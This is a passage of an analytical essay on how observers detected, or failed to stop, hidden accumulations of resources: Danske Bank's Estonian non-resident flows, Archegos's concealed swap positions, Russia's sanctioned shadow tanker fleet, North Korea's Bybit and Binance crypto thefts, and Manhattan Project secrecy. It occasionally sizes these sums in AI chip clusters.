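When a company opens an account, the bank must identify the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank must also ask what the account is for, check later payments against the answer and keep its records for at least five years. If it suspects money laundering (disguising money from crime), it must file a suspicious activity report. Estonia adopted these rules in January 2008, replacing weaker ones, according to the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law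 firm that Danske commissioned to investigate.

The reports go to a Financial Intelligence Unit, a law enforcement agency that can question people and ask foreign authorities for information. A separate body, the financial supervisor, examines whether a bank's checks work.

A bank usually sees only part of a chain of payments. Suppose a Moscow firm pays a shell company in London, which pays another with an account in Tallinn, which pays a third in Hong Kong, which buys a flat in Dubai. The Tallinn bank sees the payment from London and the payment to Hong Kong, but it may never learn about the Moscow firm or the flat. It can report that the payments look odd but can rarely tell whether the money came from a crime.

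Prosecutors can have the same difficulty. In 2022 they accused another bank, Swedbank's Estonian unit, of laundering more than €100 million, and the supervisor dropped its own proceedings so that theirs could go ahead. Two years later the prosecutors dropped their case too, because they could not prove that the money came from crime, according to ERR News' *Former finance regulator*.

### €200 billion through a small branch

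Danske, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian business in February 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. The business included a separate group of customers from outside Estonia, many of them companies registered in places such as Britain and the British Virgin Islands. The group had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers at any one time and about 10,000 in total from 2007 to 2015. Around €200 billion passed through their accounts in those years.

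That is an average of €22 billion a year, or €61 million a day. Euronews (2018) reported that Estonia's annual output was about $23 billion, so the average annual flow was roughly as large as the country's economy.

This comparison makes the flow look stranger than it was, because economic output counts what a country produces, while payment totals count the same euro every time it moves. In its *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia* (2018), Eesti Pank, the country's central bank, considered Estonia's total cross-border payments unremarkable by international standards.

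The flow stood out much more against the branch's other business. The non-resident group accounted for 2% to 4% of the branch's customers but about 40% of the value of its payments. In 2013 the group generated 99% of the branch's profits before credit losses. The group's deposits were only €1 billion at the end of 2014, so at the average rate of flow, money stayed for about 16 days.

The branch looked small from Copenhagen, with about 0.5% of the group's assets. Its share of the group's profit before tax was larger, reaching 10.7% in 2011.

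Bruun & Hjejle expected that a large part of the €200 billion in payments was suspicious but did not estimate how large, so the total is not an estimate of how much money criminals laundered. The flow also belonged to thousands of customers, so it doesn't show that any one of them moved a huge sum. Still, the roughly $300 million needed to buy 10,000 H100 chips equals only four or five days of the branch's average non-resident flow.

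### Eight years of warnings

Danske began receiving warnings the year it bought the branch. Several of these warnings failed at more than one step, so the last column of the table is a judgment.

| Date | Warning | Response | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Russia's central bank describes doubtful transactions by the branch's customers | Danske reassures Denmark's supervisor | Attribution |
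| August 2007 | Estonia's supervisor criticises the checks on non-residents | The branch reports closing 597 accounts but keeps the business | Action |
| October 2009 | A second Estonian inspection finds gaps in information about owners | The supervisor also notes considerable improvement | Attribution |
| March 2010 | Danske's managers see an unusually high number of suspicious activity reports | They accept that the branch has high standards | Recognition |
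| 2012 and 2013 | Denmark's supervisor passes on Estonian concerns | Danske repeats the branch's assurances | Action |
| June 2013 | A bank that handles the branch's dollar payments wants to stop | Another bank apparently takes over; Danske starts a review | Action |
| December 2013 | An employee reports a customer with false accounts | Auditors confirm some of the allegations; the business shrinks but continues | Action |
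| September 2014 | A third Estonian inspection finds that monitoring does not work | The supervisor issues an order in July 2015 | Reached action, after ten months |

In its letter, Russia's central bank put the doubtful transactions at "billions of rubles monthly" and mentioned tax evasion and money laundering as possible explanations. Danske told the Danish supervisor that the recent Estonian inspection had produced no "material observations". Bruun & Hjejle think it would have been more accurate to say that it had.

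In 2010 the branch accounted for 30% of suspicious activity reports in Estonia. This could mean that it had many suspicious customers or that its staff were unusually careful, and Danske's executives accepted the second explanation. The reports alone can't show which explanation is right, because a bank that checks more carefully will find more suspicious activity to report.

The law firm's figures for individual customers make the reassuring explanation look weak. Over the years the branch filed reports on 653 of its roughly 10,000 non-resident customers, while the Financial Intelligence Unit inquired about 1,007. Some customers appear in both counts.

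The review that began in 2013 produced another warning. A memo described how ten intermediaries, firms that moved money for their own clients, could use Russian government bonds to send it abroad. According to the memo, the branch did not fully know who those clients were. A draft had included a statement that the arrangement could be used for money laundering, but someone in the branch's management had it removed. When executives discussed shrinking the non-resident business that October, Danske's chief executive called for "a middle ground".

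The whistleblower wrote to Danske's head office on December 27, 2013. One customer had filed false accounts with Britain's company register. According to the whistleblower, a branch employee then helped it file corrected accounts that were also false. Auditors travelled to Estonia in February. A branch employee told them that the branch left some owners unidentified because naming them could cause the clients trouble if Russian authorities asked for information.

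The chief executive suggested that his colleagues consider stopping new business and winding down the rest. Managers stopped the bond trading and restricted new accounts, but some intermediaries kept making payments. Nobody properly investigated all of the whistleblower's allegations. The compliance department argued that there was no need to tell the authorities because it did not yet suspect money laundering. Denmark's supervisor learned only in January 2015 that Danske's earlier assurances had been wrong.

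In a draft report of September 2014, the Estonian supervisor accused the branch of putting profit ahead of its legal duties. The branch rejected 28 of the report's 35 observations, partly accepted six and fully accepted one.

In *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018), the Estonian supervisor Finantsinspektsioon treats the law firm's findings as support for its own work. It did warn about the branch repeatedly, and Eesti Pank lists five years in which Finantsinspektsioon informed its Danish counterpart. But the supervisor also gave Danske some reassurance by approving the minutes of an April 2013 meeting, which stated that the branch's written rules were satisfactory. The branch itself had drafted that passage.

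The branch also depended on foreign banks to make payments in dollars. In July 2015 the bank that handled most of these payments said it was uncomfortable with some of them. It reviewed ten of the branch's customers and was satisfied with only one. Its withdrawal and the supervisor's order finally led Danske to close nearly all the accounts by the end of the year.

An outsider with the power to act had therefore recognized the problem within months of Danske's purchase, but the business ran for another eight years. The wider public learned about it mainly from press reports in 2017. Most of the delay came between recognizing the problem and acting on it, and the branch's profits gave Danske a reason to accept reassuring explanations.

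Danske did not plead guilty until 2022, when it admitted conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million paid to other authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. It had sent $160 billion through American banks for its non-resident customers while lying to those banks about its anti-money-laundering checks.

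### What the shell companies hid

Many of the customers would have looked suspicious to someone who compared a few records. By September 2018, Bruun & Hjejle had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those with the most warning signs, and found nearly all of them suspicious. Around 3,500 shared addresses, telephone numbers or other details with suspicious customers. Another 1,700 had payments that did not fit the revenue in their public accounts. In one case, 53 Danish partnerships used just seven addresses in Copenhagen.

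The investigators had advantages over the branch's staff. They could search all the branch's customers and payments with software built for the purpose, and they counted a customer as suspicious if they could not disprove a suspicion. The branch mostly checked customers by hand and generally had no automatic screening of incoming payments. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system but decided in 2008 that this would cost too much.

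Some employees may not have wanted to find anything. The law firm judged 42 employees and agents suspicious, and Danske reported eight former employees to the police, but in 2018 the firm could not say how much criminal collusion there had been. According to the court documents from 2022, employees conspired with customers to disguise transactions, partly through shell companies.

A company can be recognized as suspicious without anyone knowing who controls it. In September 2017, journalists with leaked bank records reported that four British shell companies with accounts at the branch had allegedly laundered $2.9 billion linked to Azerbaijan. The branch's review found that all four had the same registered beneficial owner. That shared owner is much better evidence of a single actor than the €200 billion total, but a registered owner can be a stand-in for someone else. Pass-through companies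 in the chip trade and opaque owners of oil tankers also make it hard to tell who is in control.

Even a correct name might not have exposed the origin of the money. An intermediary can be a real company with a real owner and still mix the funds of many clients whom the bank has never met. To trace those funds, an investigator would need the intermediary's records, which may be in a country that refuses to help.

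### How Archegos hid the size of its bets

Archegos managed the money of its founder, Bill Hwang. Shell companies were unnecessary because the banks knew who their customer was. But they did not know how much he had bet in total across all the banks.

In the United States, an investor who acquires 5% of a listed company's shares has to disclose it publicly. Axios' *Here's what Bill Hwang's indictment says* (2022) explains that Hwang often used swaps instead, which are contracts whose payouts follow a share's price. Swaps are legal and common. According to the NZ Herald, Archegos typically bought shares until it held nearly 5%, then switched to swaps, for which the bank bought and held the shares.

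Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $10 each. An investor buys 4 million, just under the limit. He then signs a swap for 8 million shares with each of six banks. If the price rises by a dollar, each bank owes him $8 million, and if it falls by a dollar, he owes each bank the same amount. To cover its promise, each bank buys 8 million shares.

The investor now gains or loses as if he owned 52% of the company:

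4 million + (6 × 8 million) = 52 million shares

Each bank knows about its own 8 million and can ask him about the rest, but he may lie. The public sees nothing in his name. If a bank discloses its large holding, it does so under its own name, and the public still can't tell that all six banks bought for the same client.

The missing total matters to the banks because it determines what happens if they have to sell. Suppose the investor gives each bank a deposit of $16 million, or 20% of the $80 million in shares. If the price drops to $8, his losses use up the deposits. The banks ask for more money, he can't pay, and they all sell. Each bank had planned for a sale of 8 million shares, but together they sell 48 million, nearly half the company. If the banks get an average of $6 a share, each loses $16 million even after keeping the deposit.

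Archegos did this on a very large scale. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, put the firm's value at about $1.5 billion in March 2020, with $10 billion of exposure to shares. By March 2021 its value had reached $36 billion. *Archegos founder Bill Hwang indicted in fraud case* (Neumeister, 2022) reports that prosecutors accused Hwang of lying to banks so that he could expand his portfolio to $160 billion, about 16 times its size a year earlier.

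Institutional Investor's *Prosecutors Charge Archegos' Bill Hwang with Market Manipulation, Fraud, and Conspiracy* reports that Archegos had exposure to more than half of the freely traded shares of some companies. Buying on that scale affects share prices, which are public. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had long complained of manipulation in one of the stocks, the Chinese education company GSX Techedu. Some people in the market had therefore noticed something odd, but they couldn't tell from the share price who was buying.

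Archegos's hidden positions came to light when it could no longer meet the banks' demands for cash. By then, the banks could only compete to sell first. More than $100 billion of market value disappeared within days, and the banks lost over $10 billion (Farrell and Griffin, 2021).

The firm's head trader and its chief risk officer pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors, according to NTD's *US Charges Archegos Founder Hwang, Alleges 'Brazen' Fraud, Manipulation Scheme*. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison that November.

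Archegos is better evidence than Danske that a single actor can secretly become very large, though its wealth was hard to use. On paper, its $36 billion would pay for 120 clusters of 10,000 H100 chips each. But Hwang would first have had to turn his bets into cash, and closing them would have led the banks to sell shares whose prices his own buying had driven up. Much of the fortune would probably have been lost before he could spend it on chips.

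### Totals that reveal hidden money

A regulator with every bank's list of swaps could have found Archegos by adding up the entries under its name. Totals can also reveal hidden activity when individual records are misleading or anonymous, and one total in Estonia was very informative.

Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, collected figures on each bank's cross-border payments. *Danske Bank was behind large share of Estonian cross-border payments in 2008-2015* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2018) reports that Danske handled €29.8 billion of outgoing payments in 2013, 41.3% of the country's total. Yet Danske and a smaller bank, Versobank, together held only about 10% of the banking market's assets. These figures were enough to show that Danske's business was unusual, even without identifying any of its customers.

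The public could not make this comparison at the time, because the law prohibited the central bank from publishing figures for individual banks. It released them in October 2018, after the banks asked it to. A bank's large share of payments could also have had an innocent explanation, such as specialising in foreign trade, so the figures were a good reason to inspect the branch but could not replace an inspection.

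The economist Gabriel Zucman used a mismatch between countries' accounts to estimate how much wealth people hold in tax havens. If investment funds in Luxembourg have issued shares worth €100 billion, but all countries together record only €80 billion of those shares among their residents' assets, the other €20 billion must belong to people whose holdings no country has recorded. This can happen when, for example, a French resident holds fund shares through a Swiss bank. Luxembourg counts the shares as owed to a foreigner, Switzerland leaves them out because the owner is not a Swiss resident, and France may have no record of them.

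Statistical errors can also produce gaps, but Swiss figures showed that foreign customers held much of their money in Luxembourg funds, which fits Zucman's explanation. In 2013 he estimated that about 8% of households' financial wealth worldwide was in tax havens and that official statistics missed roughly three-quarters of it. A decade later the EU Tax Observatory, a research group that he directs, estimated that offshore household wealth equalled about 10% of world GDP and that only around a quarter of it escaped tax.

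Neither estimate identifies owners. The subtraction in the example would give the same €20 billion whether the missing money belonged to one billionaire or to 20,000 people with a million euros each. Cambridge's estimate of bitcoin mining in China has the same limitation. An actor may therefore stay hidden even when the total is widely known.

The owners' names have to come from the institutions that hold the accounts. Since 2017, banks in more than a hundred countries have begun reporting foreign customers' accounts to the tax authorities of the customers' home countries, which is probably a major reason less offshore wealth now escapes tax. This reporting works best when customers hold accounts in their own names. When a shell company holds the account, the bank first has to find out who controls the company, and Danske's Estonian branch often had not done so.

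## Sanctions evasion that is seen and continues: Russia's tankers and North Korea's cryptocurrency

Danske's non-resident business ran for eight years after officials first warned about it, but most of the public didn't hear about it until 2017. Russia and North Korea have kept accumulating resources in full public view. Russia exports oil on hundreds of tankers that the European Union has put on a public list, and North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, whose movements anyone with an internet connection can follow. Being noticed has not been enough to stop either accumulation from growing.

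### Russia's shadow fleet

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil. Western companies could still ship and insure the oil only if it sold below the cap. To sell for more, Russia needed ships and insurance from elsewhere. It turned to the shadow fleet, a loose network of mostly old, lightly regulated tankers that carry Russian oil and gas outside the Western rules.

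The fleet had about 940 ships in 2025, or 17% of the world's oil tankers, according to New York Times figures cited in Channel 24's *Санкційні обмеження* (2026). That was 45% more than in 2024. The ships were about 20 years old on average, compared with 13 for oil tankers in general. By early 2026, some experts thought that as many as one in five tankers in international trade might belong to a shadow fleet, though this share may include ships that serve other sanctioned countries, such as Iran.

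Channel 24 also reports that tankers under restrictions carry up to 80% of Russia's oil exports. That figure seems to include ships that risk sanctions because they carry oil for Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which the United States sanctioned in October 2025. Ships that a government has individually sanctioned probably carry a smaller share.

The EU began listing ships in June 2024. Its list has grown with almost every round of sanctions:

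| Date | Ships on the EU list |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | nearly 600 |
| 20th package, 2026 | 632 |
| 21st package, July 2026 | 673 |
| 22nd package, proposed November 2026 | more than 70 additional ships |

The EU's 20th sanctions package added 46 ships and removed 11 that were complying again, according to Ship & Bunker's *EU Sanctions Expand to 632 Russian Shadow Fleet Vessels*. The latest proposal would also ban every tanker insured in Russia. PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026) notes that all 27 member states must first agree and that the European Commission did not explain how it would enforce the ban. Britain and the United States keep their own lists, which partly overlap with the EU's.

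### How observers find a tanker

A tanker that carries a million barrels of oil is more than 250 metres long. International rules require it to broadcast its identity, position and speed by radio so that other ships can avoid it. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the broadcasts, and several companies publish them on maps. Each ship also keeps the same identification number for life, even if a new owner changes its name and flag.

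Crews can switch the transmitter off. The Insider's *ЕС впервые внес в санкционный список бункеровщик, заправляющий танкеры «теневого флота»* reports that the EU cites this practice in its reasons for sanctions. But a ship that stops broadcasting near a Russian oil terminal leaves a gap in its tracking record, and an analyst can look for a hull of the right length in satellite images from those days. Radar satellites can take such images at night and through cloud.

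There are also relatively few tankers to search through. If 940 ships are 17% of the total, the world has about 5,500 oil tankers, and nearly all of them have a permanent number. Someone searching for a hidden data center may have to consider millions of buildings that aren't numbered in any registry.

Hiring crews for the fleet leaves traces on land too. The Insider found that recruitment companies in six countries, including Ukraine, had published at least 1,000 job advertisements for sailors on shadow fleet ships since the full-scale war began.

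Public identification of ships still produces errors. Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of 20 ships in 2026 and listed two gas carriers, the *Avacha* and the *Chaivo*, under the same hull number, according to UA.News' *The Main Intelligence Directorate (GUR) has released information on 20 vessels* (2026). Two ships can't share a hull number, so at least one entry must be wrong.

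### Who owns the ships

Tudor Maritime, a little-known Marshall Islands company, bought both gas carriers in spring 2026, one from a Chinese company and one from a Greek company. By July they were sailing under the Russian flag and managed by a newly founded Russian company. The sale itself shows only Tudor Maritime as the buyer, but Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia bought the ships through front companies. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making this claim, though the flag and the new manager are consistent with it.

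Shell companies caused the same difficulty at Danske, but investigators can trace a ship through its earlier owners. On November 16, 2026, the EU sanctioned 113 people and organisations, including shipping businesses registered in Oman, the Seychelles, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Several of the companies had ties to ships once owned by Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, or its affiliates, according to PortNews' *EU sanctions tanker owners and managers tied to Russian oil trade*.

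Such tracing is slower than the evasion. gCaptain's *Western Sanctions Surge as UK Hits Russian Oil Firms* reports that in December 2025 Britain and the EU sanctioned a businessman whose network had grown since 2022 into one of the largest traders of Russian oil. A new company can take over a ship within weeks, while the EU needs the agreement of all its members to list one.

### What happens to a ship on the list

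An EU listing bars a ship from EU ports and from EU companies' services, such as insurance. A tanker sailing from the Baltic to India or China may not need either. Even so, listed ships take longer routes and avoid ports with strict controls. Channel 24 reports that The Economist found a ship's productivity, roughly the amount of oil it moves in a given time, falls by 30% in the six months after an EU listing and by 70% after an American one.

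Russia needs about 43% more ships to move the same amount of oil if each ship is 30% less productive (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), and more than three times as many if each is 70% less productive.

The fleet's growth may have made up for the loss. If all of the nearly 600 ships on the EU list in December 2025 were 30% less productive, Russia lost the equivalent of about 180 ships, but the fleet had grown by about 290 ships in a year. The loss would have matched this growth only if roughly 275 of the listed ships were also on the American list and had lost 70% of their productivity rather than 30%. This calculation assumes that all the ships are the same size and that the effect lasts longer than six months.

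The sanctions may also cause some of the growth. Some experts think a listed tanker loses its legal business but keeps operating, so a ship that once carried both Russian and other oil may end up carrying only sanctioned cargoes.

Ordinary tankers lose value as they age, but tankers suited to this trade have become more expensive because Russia is buying so many replacements. This is good evidence that the restrictions raised Russia's costs and that Russia was willing to pay them.

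### Boardings, flags and revenue

European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers since the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia's shadow fleet* (2026). That is 1% to 2% of the 2025 fleet. A paper for a ministers' meeting in Paris that December claimed the allies' actions had deterred evasion and caused "significant costs and delays", but the governments that wrote it were judging their own policy.

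European navies are short of ships and crews, and boarding can be dangerous. In May 2025 the Estonian navy tried to divert a suspected tanker for inspection. Estonia said that Russia sent a fighter jet, and the Estonians gave up. They knew where the ship was and what they suspected it of, but their attempt failed at the last of the five steps because a stronger country was prepared to protect it.

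Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, thinks diplomacy puts more pressure on Russia than boardings do. African countries have removed hundreds of ships from their registers at the EU's request, according to Channel 24's *Європі загрожує катастрофа через "тіньовий флот" Росії* (2026). A ship without a valid flag is easier to inspect and detain, and insurers, banks and traders hesitate to deal with it. But owners can look for another register, and the Paris paper describes changes of flag as increasingly frequent.

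At the end of 2025, gCaptain reported that Russia's oil revenue had fallen by more than a quarter in a year, to its lowest since the invasion. In the first nine months of 2026, tax revenue from oil and gas production was 17% lower than a year earlier, even though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted the world market and oil prices were high. But Ukrainian attacks on refineries, interruptions in supply and a stronger rouble also reduced this revenue. The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil make it even harder to attribute the fall to the tracking of tankers, because they target the sellers of the oil and would hurt Russia even if nobody tracked its ships.

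### Payments that anyone can read

Cryptocurrency payments leave an even better record than ships do. Thousands of computers hold copies of a blockchain, a public list of every payment made in a currency. Each entry gives the amount, the time and the addresses involved. An address works like an account number, but no bank has checked who holds it, and anyone can create as many as they like.

The first two of the five steps are therefore automatic. A large theft is also usually easy to recognise, because the victim knows it did not authorise the payments. Attribution takes more work. Analysts look for addresses that seem to be controlled by the same party and compare the thief's behaviour with that seen in earlier thefts. Governments may add unpublished intelligence.

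On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea in an alert, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI listed about 50 cryptocurrency addresses connected with the thieves and asked companies to block payments from those addresses. By then, the thieves had spread some of the money over thousands of addresses.

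Bybit (2026) reported in August 2026, almost a year and a half after the theft, that it had recovered about $48.4 million (3.2% of the stolen money) and that more than 28 exchanges and other custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more (2.0%). Observers could watch the theft almost as it happened and knew within a week whom to blame, but about 95% of the money had been neither recovered nor frozen.

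### The Binance theft

The same North Korean group, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor, robbed Binance, the world's largest exchange, on October 29, 2026. About $6.36 billion left its accounts, most of it within 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea two days later and published 628 addresses, as Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports.

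| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | $1.5 billion | about $6.3 billion |
| Time until the FBI named North Korea | 5 days | 2 days |
| Frozen | $30.5 million (2%) | more than $2.7 billion (about 43%) |
| Returned to the exchange | $48.4 million (3%) | $27.8 million (0.4%) |
| Date of the last two figures | August 2026 | November and December 2026 |

The difference in how much was frozen comes largely from what the thieves took. Most of Bybit's loss was in ether, a currency that no company controls. Binance also lost billions in stablecoins, which are tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for a dollar each. The issuer can freeze them wherever they are. Issuers and a security council with special powers over one network froze most of the $2.7 billion. The thieves kept another $2.4 billion in currencies that have no issuer, although it was just as visible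 to everyone.

The freezes also came before anyone had publicly named the thief. Money began leaving Binance around 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time, and the first freezes were in place by 5:14 p.m., according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). An issuer needs to know that coins are stolen, but it can freeze them without knowing who stole them. So when someone directly controls the asset, attribution can matter less than the five-step chain suggests.

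Even 54 minutes was too long to prevent the accumulation, because the thieves had most of the money after 20 minutes. Observers could only try to recover some of it. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* (2026) reports that the preparations took months and involved breaking into an employee's device. Those preparations did not appear on any blockchain, so the public record began only with the theft.

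Freezing the stolen money keeps North Korea from using it but does not by itself return it to Binance. In November the US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. A judge normally has to decide who has a valid claim before the government returns anything, according to AP's *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). The first $27.8 million reached Binance in early December, from a stablecoin whose issuer could move the tokens without the thieves' consent, according to Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

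### Yearly thefts and a record in 2026

North Korea's thefts have not shrunk as tracing has improved. News outlets and the tracing companies published the annual estimates below.

| Year | Estimated thefts by North Korea |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $660 million |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion |
| 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion |

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis, and the one for 2026 from TRM Labs. Both companies sell tracing services, so they benefit when customers believe the threat is large and tracing works. Anyone can check how much money left an exchange, but outsiders find it much harder to check the claim that North Korea took it.

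The companies also disagree about how much North Korea has stolen. Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025) gives Chainalysis's cumulative total as $6.75 billion. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion since 2017, including the $7.4 billion from 2026, which leaves $5.4 billion for the earlier years. Chainalysis's total is a quarter higher than that, perhaps because it includes thefts that TRM Labs does not attribute to North Korea.

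TRM Labs estimated that the thefts totaled $643 million in the first half of 2026, down from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). The Bybit theft accounted for $1.5 billion of the 2025 figure, which explains most of the apparent decline. A single theft also explains the later record. Without the largest theft of each year, the total rose from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026. This comparison mixes two companies' estimates, but it gives no sign that tracing slowed the thefts.

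Public attribution can also be disputed for political reasons. President Trump, who had often pointed to his diplomacy with Kim Jong Un, responded to the FBI's statement on Binance by saying "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). The prosecutors and the FBI went ahead with the seizures anyway. A response that needed the president's approval, such as new sanctions or military action, might not have gone ahead.

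### Whether being noticed slowed growth

These cases may show that detecting evasion achieves little without the power to act on it. Detection may also have raised the evaders' costs and kept their operations smaller than they would otherwise have been. Both can be true, and the most useful evidence comes from comparing cases that observers could see equally well but had different powers to act on.

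The clearest comparison is between stablecoins and ether, which the same thieves took from the same exchange on the same day. Issuers could freeze only the stablecoins. The American and EU ship lists provide a weaker comparison. A listed tanker is equally visible from Washington and Brussels, but an American listing affects its productivity more than twice as much as an EU one, probably because banks and buyers around the world fear losing access to the dollar. Part of the gap may also exist because the United States chose different ships from the EU.

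The power to act would also have achieved little without visibility. An issuer can't freeze stolen coins without knowing where they are, and a port can't turn away a sanctioned ship that it doesn't recognize. The freezes after the Binance theft cut the thieves' usable gain by about 43%, which is the best evidence that being noticed can make an accumulation smaller. By Chainalysis's figures, the thieves also lost about $40 million in value, less than 1% of what they stole, in their hurry to keep ahead of the freezes.

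It is harder to tell how large the fleet or the thefts would have become without monitoring. Without tracking and sanctions lists, Russia might have needed fewer ships because each would have carried more oil, so the fleet's size is a poor measure of whether enforcement failed. Russia's oil income is a better measure, but too many other things affect it to isolate the effect of being noticed. The evidence that being noticed raised the costs of evasion is stronger than the evidence that it limited the growth of evasion.

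Both actors also have state protection. Russia could send a fighter jet to help a tanker, and the FBI can't arrest hackers in Pyongyang. A private company with the same fleet would have ships in foreign ports and managers police could arrest, so exposure would probably hurt it much more. These cases are therefore better evidence about governments that can tolerate being caught than about companies or criminals.

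Governments can also have trouble using what they gather. The $2.4 billion in currencies without an issuer would pay for more than seven clusters of 10,000 H100 chips at ordinary prices. To buy them, North Korea would have to find a seller who would accept money that the FBI has asked companies to refuse, and then get the chips past export controls. Smugglers do get chips into China, but North Korea would probably have to pay much more than the ordinary price.

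## The Manhattan Project

Russia and North Korea kept growing in public because their opponents had little power to stop them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, was secret. The US government ran it and had power over almost everyone who had evidence of its growth.

The project employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, according to the archived online history *Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. Oak Ridge covered about 240 square kilometres. It employed 82,000 people in May 1945 and had about 75,000 residents that summer, according to an official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge. Less than three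 years after construction began, Oak Ridge was the fifth-largest city in Tennessee.

### A seventh of America's electricity

Many accounts claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* traces the claim to the 1987 memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who headed the Manhattan District. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the figure for the end of the war, while a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* gives it for the whole period from 1943 to 1945.

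The highest sustained use came in August 1945, when Oak Ridge consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), an average load of 269 MW. National generation was fairly steady from 1943 to 1945 and averaged 272.8 billion kWh a year, so:

272.8 billion kWh ÷ 12 months ≈ 22.7 billion kWh a month

0.2 billion kWh ÷ 22.7 billion kWh ≈ 0.9%

One-seventh of national generation would have been an average load of about 4,450 MW, but the equipment bringing power to Oak Ridge could deliver only 310 MW. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplied the site, had a total capacity of only 2,507 MW. Reed suspects that Nichols was remembering Oak Ridge's share of TVA's capacity, since 310 MW is about 12% of 2,507 MW. Even if Oak Ridge had used 50% more power than Reed's figure, it would have used only 1.3% of national generation.

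Most of the electricity went to Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with electromagnets. It used just over 1.6 billion kWh from November 1943 to July 1945, or about 0.3% of national generation over those 21 months. In 1957 the nuclear weapons complex used 6.7% of American electricity, according to notes on *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and *Dark Sun*, but its existence was public by then.

Oak Ridge's load was 0.9% of the national total, which a reader of national statistics could easily have missed. TVA was bound to notice it, because Oak Ridge was its second-largest customer and TVA had designed and built several of the power lines. But a very large load did not by itself indicate an atomic bomb, since another customer used even more.

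### Who held the evidence

| Trace | Who could see it | A likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | TVA | Other war industries used huge amounts too |
| Land seizures | Evicted families, county officials, courts | The Army needed land for the war |
| Materials and rail freight | Suppliers, railways, wartime supply agencies | Other war plants needed them too |
| Spending | Army officials, congressional committees | Ordinary weapons production |
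| Missing physics papers | Readers of scientific journals abroad | Physicists were busy with other war work |

The government could not hide the land seizures from the people who lived there. In the fall of 1942, some residents found notices on their fence posts telling them to leave, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. Within a year, the government had removed all the residents. Anderson County lost about one-seventh of its land and Roane County about one-eighth. A few owners challenged the price in court, which they could do without knowing why the Army wanted the land.

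Someone who watched the gates for a year would have seen trains and lorries bring enormous quantities of material into a huge factory that shipped almost nothing. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb weighed less than 100 kilograms. The Manhattan District (1947) lists the agencies that ranked orders for scarce supplies in its volume on priorities. These agencies could also see the project's demand, but they were handling orders for the rest of the war at the same time.

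### Why so few people understood it

The war made new factories, guarded gates and sudden orders normal. TVA was producing ingredients for explosives, chemical weapons and synthetic rubber, according to the wartime account *Tennessee Valley Authority*. About two-thirds of the electricity it sold in 1942 went to war production.

Most workers knew only what their own jobs required. According to Y-12 (2013), the word "uranium" was classified, and many local people first heard it after the bombing of Hiroshima. The precautions had gaps, though. Staff assigned numbers starting with 92, the atomic number of uranium, to the buildings that processed it.

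Security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of project information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 officers investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the destructive energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

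On June 28, 1943, the head of the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Compliance was voluntary, but the press mostly cooperated. Censors often intervened only after a story had appeared.

*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a March 1944 article by a Cleveland Press columnist as the project's worst press leak. The columnist had gone on holiday to New Mexico and wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also repeated rumours that Oppenheimer was developing poison gas or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who directed the whole project, had the columnist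 investigated, and the censors stopped Time magazine from running a related story.

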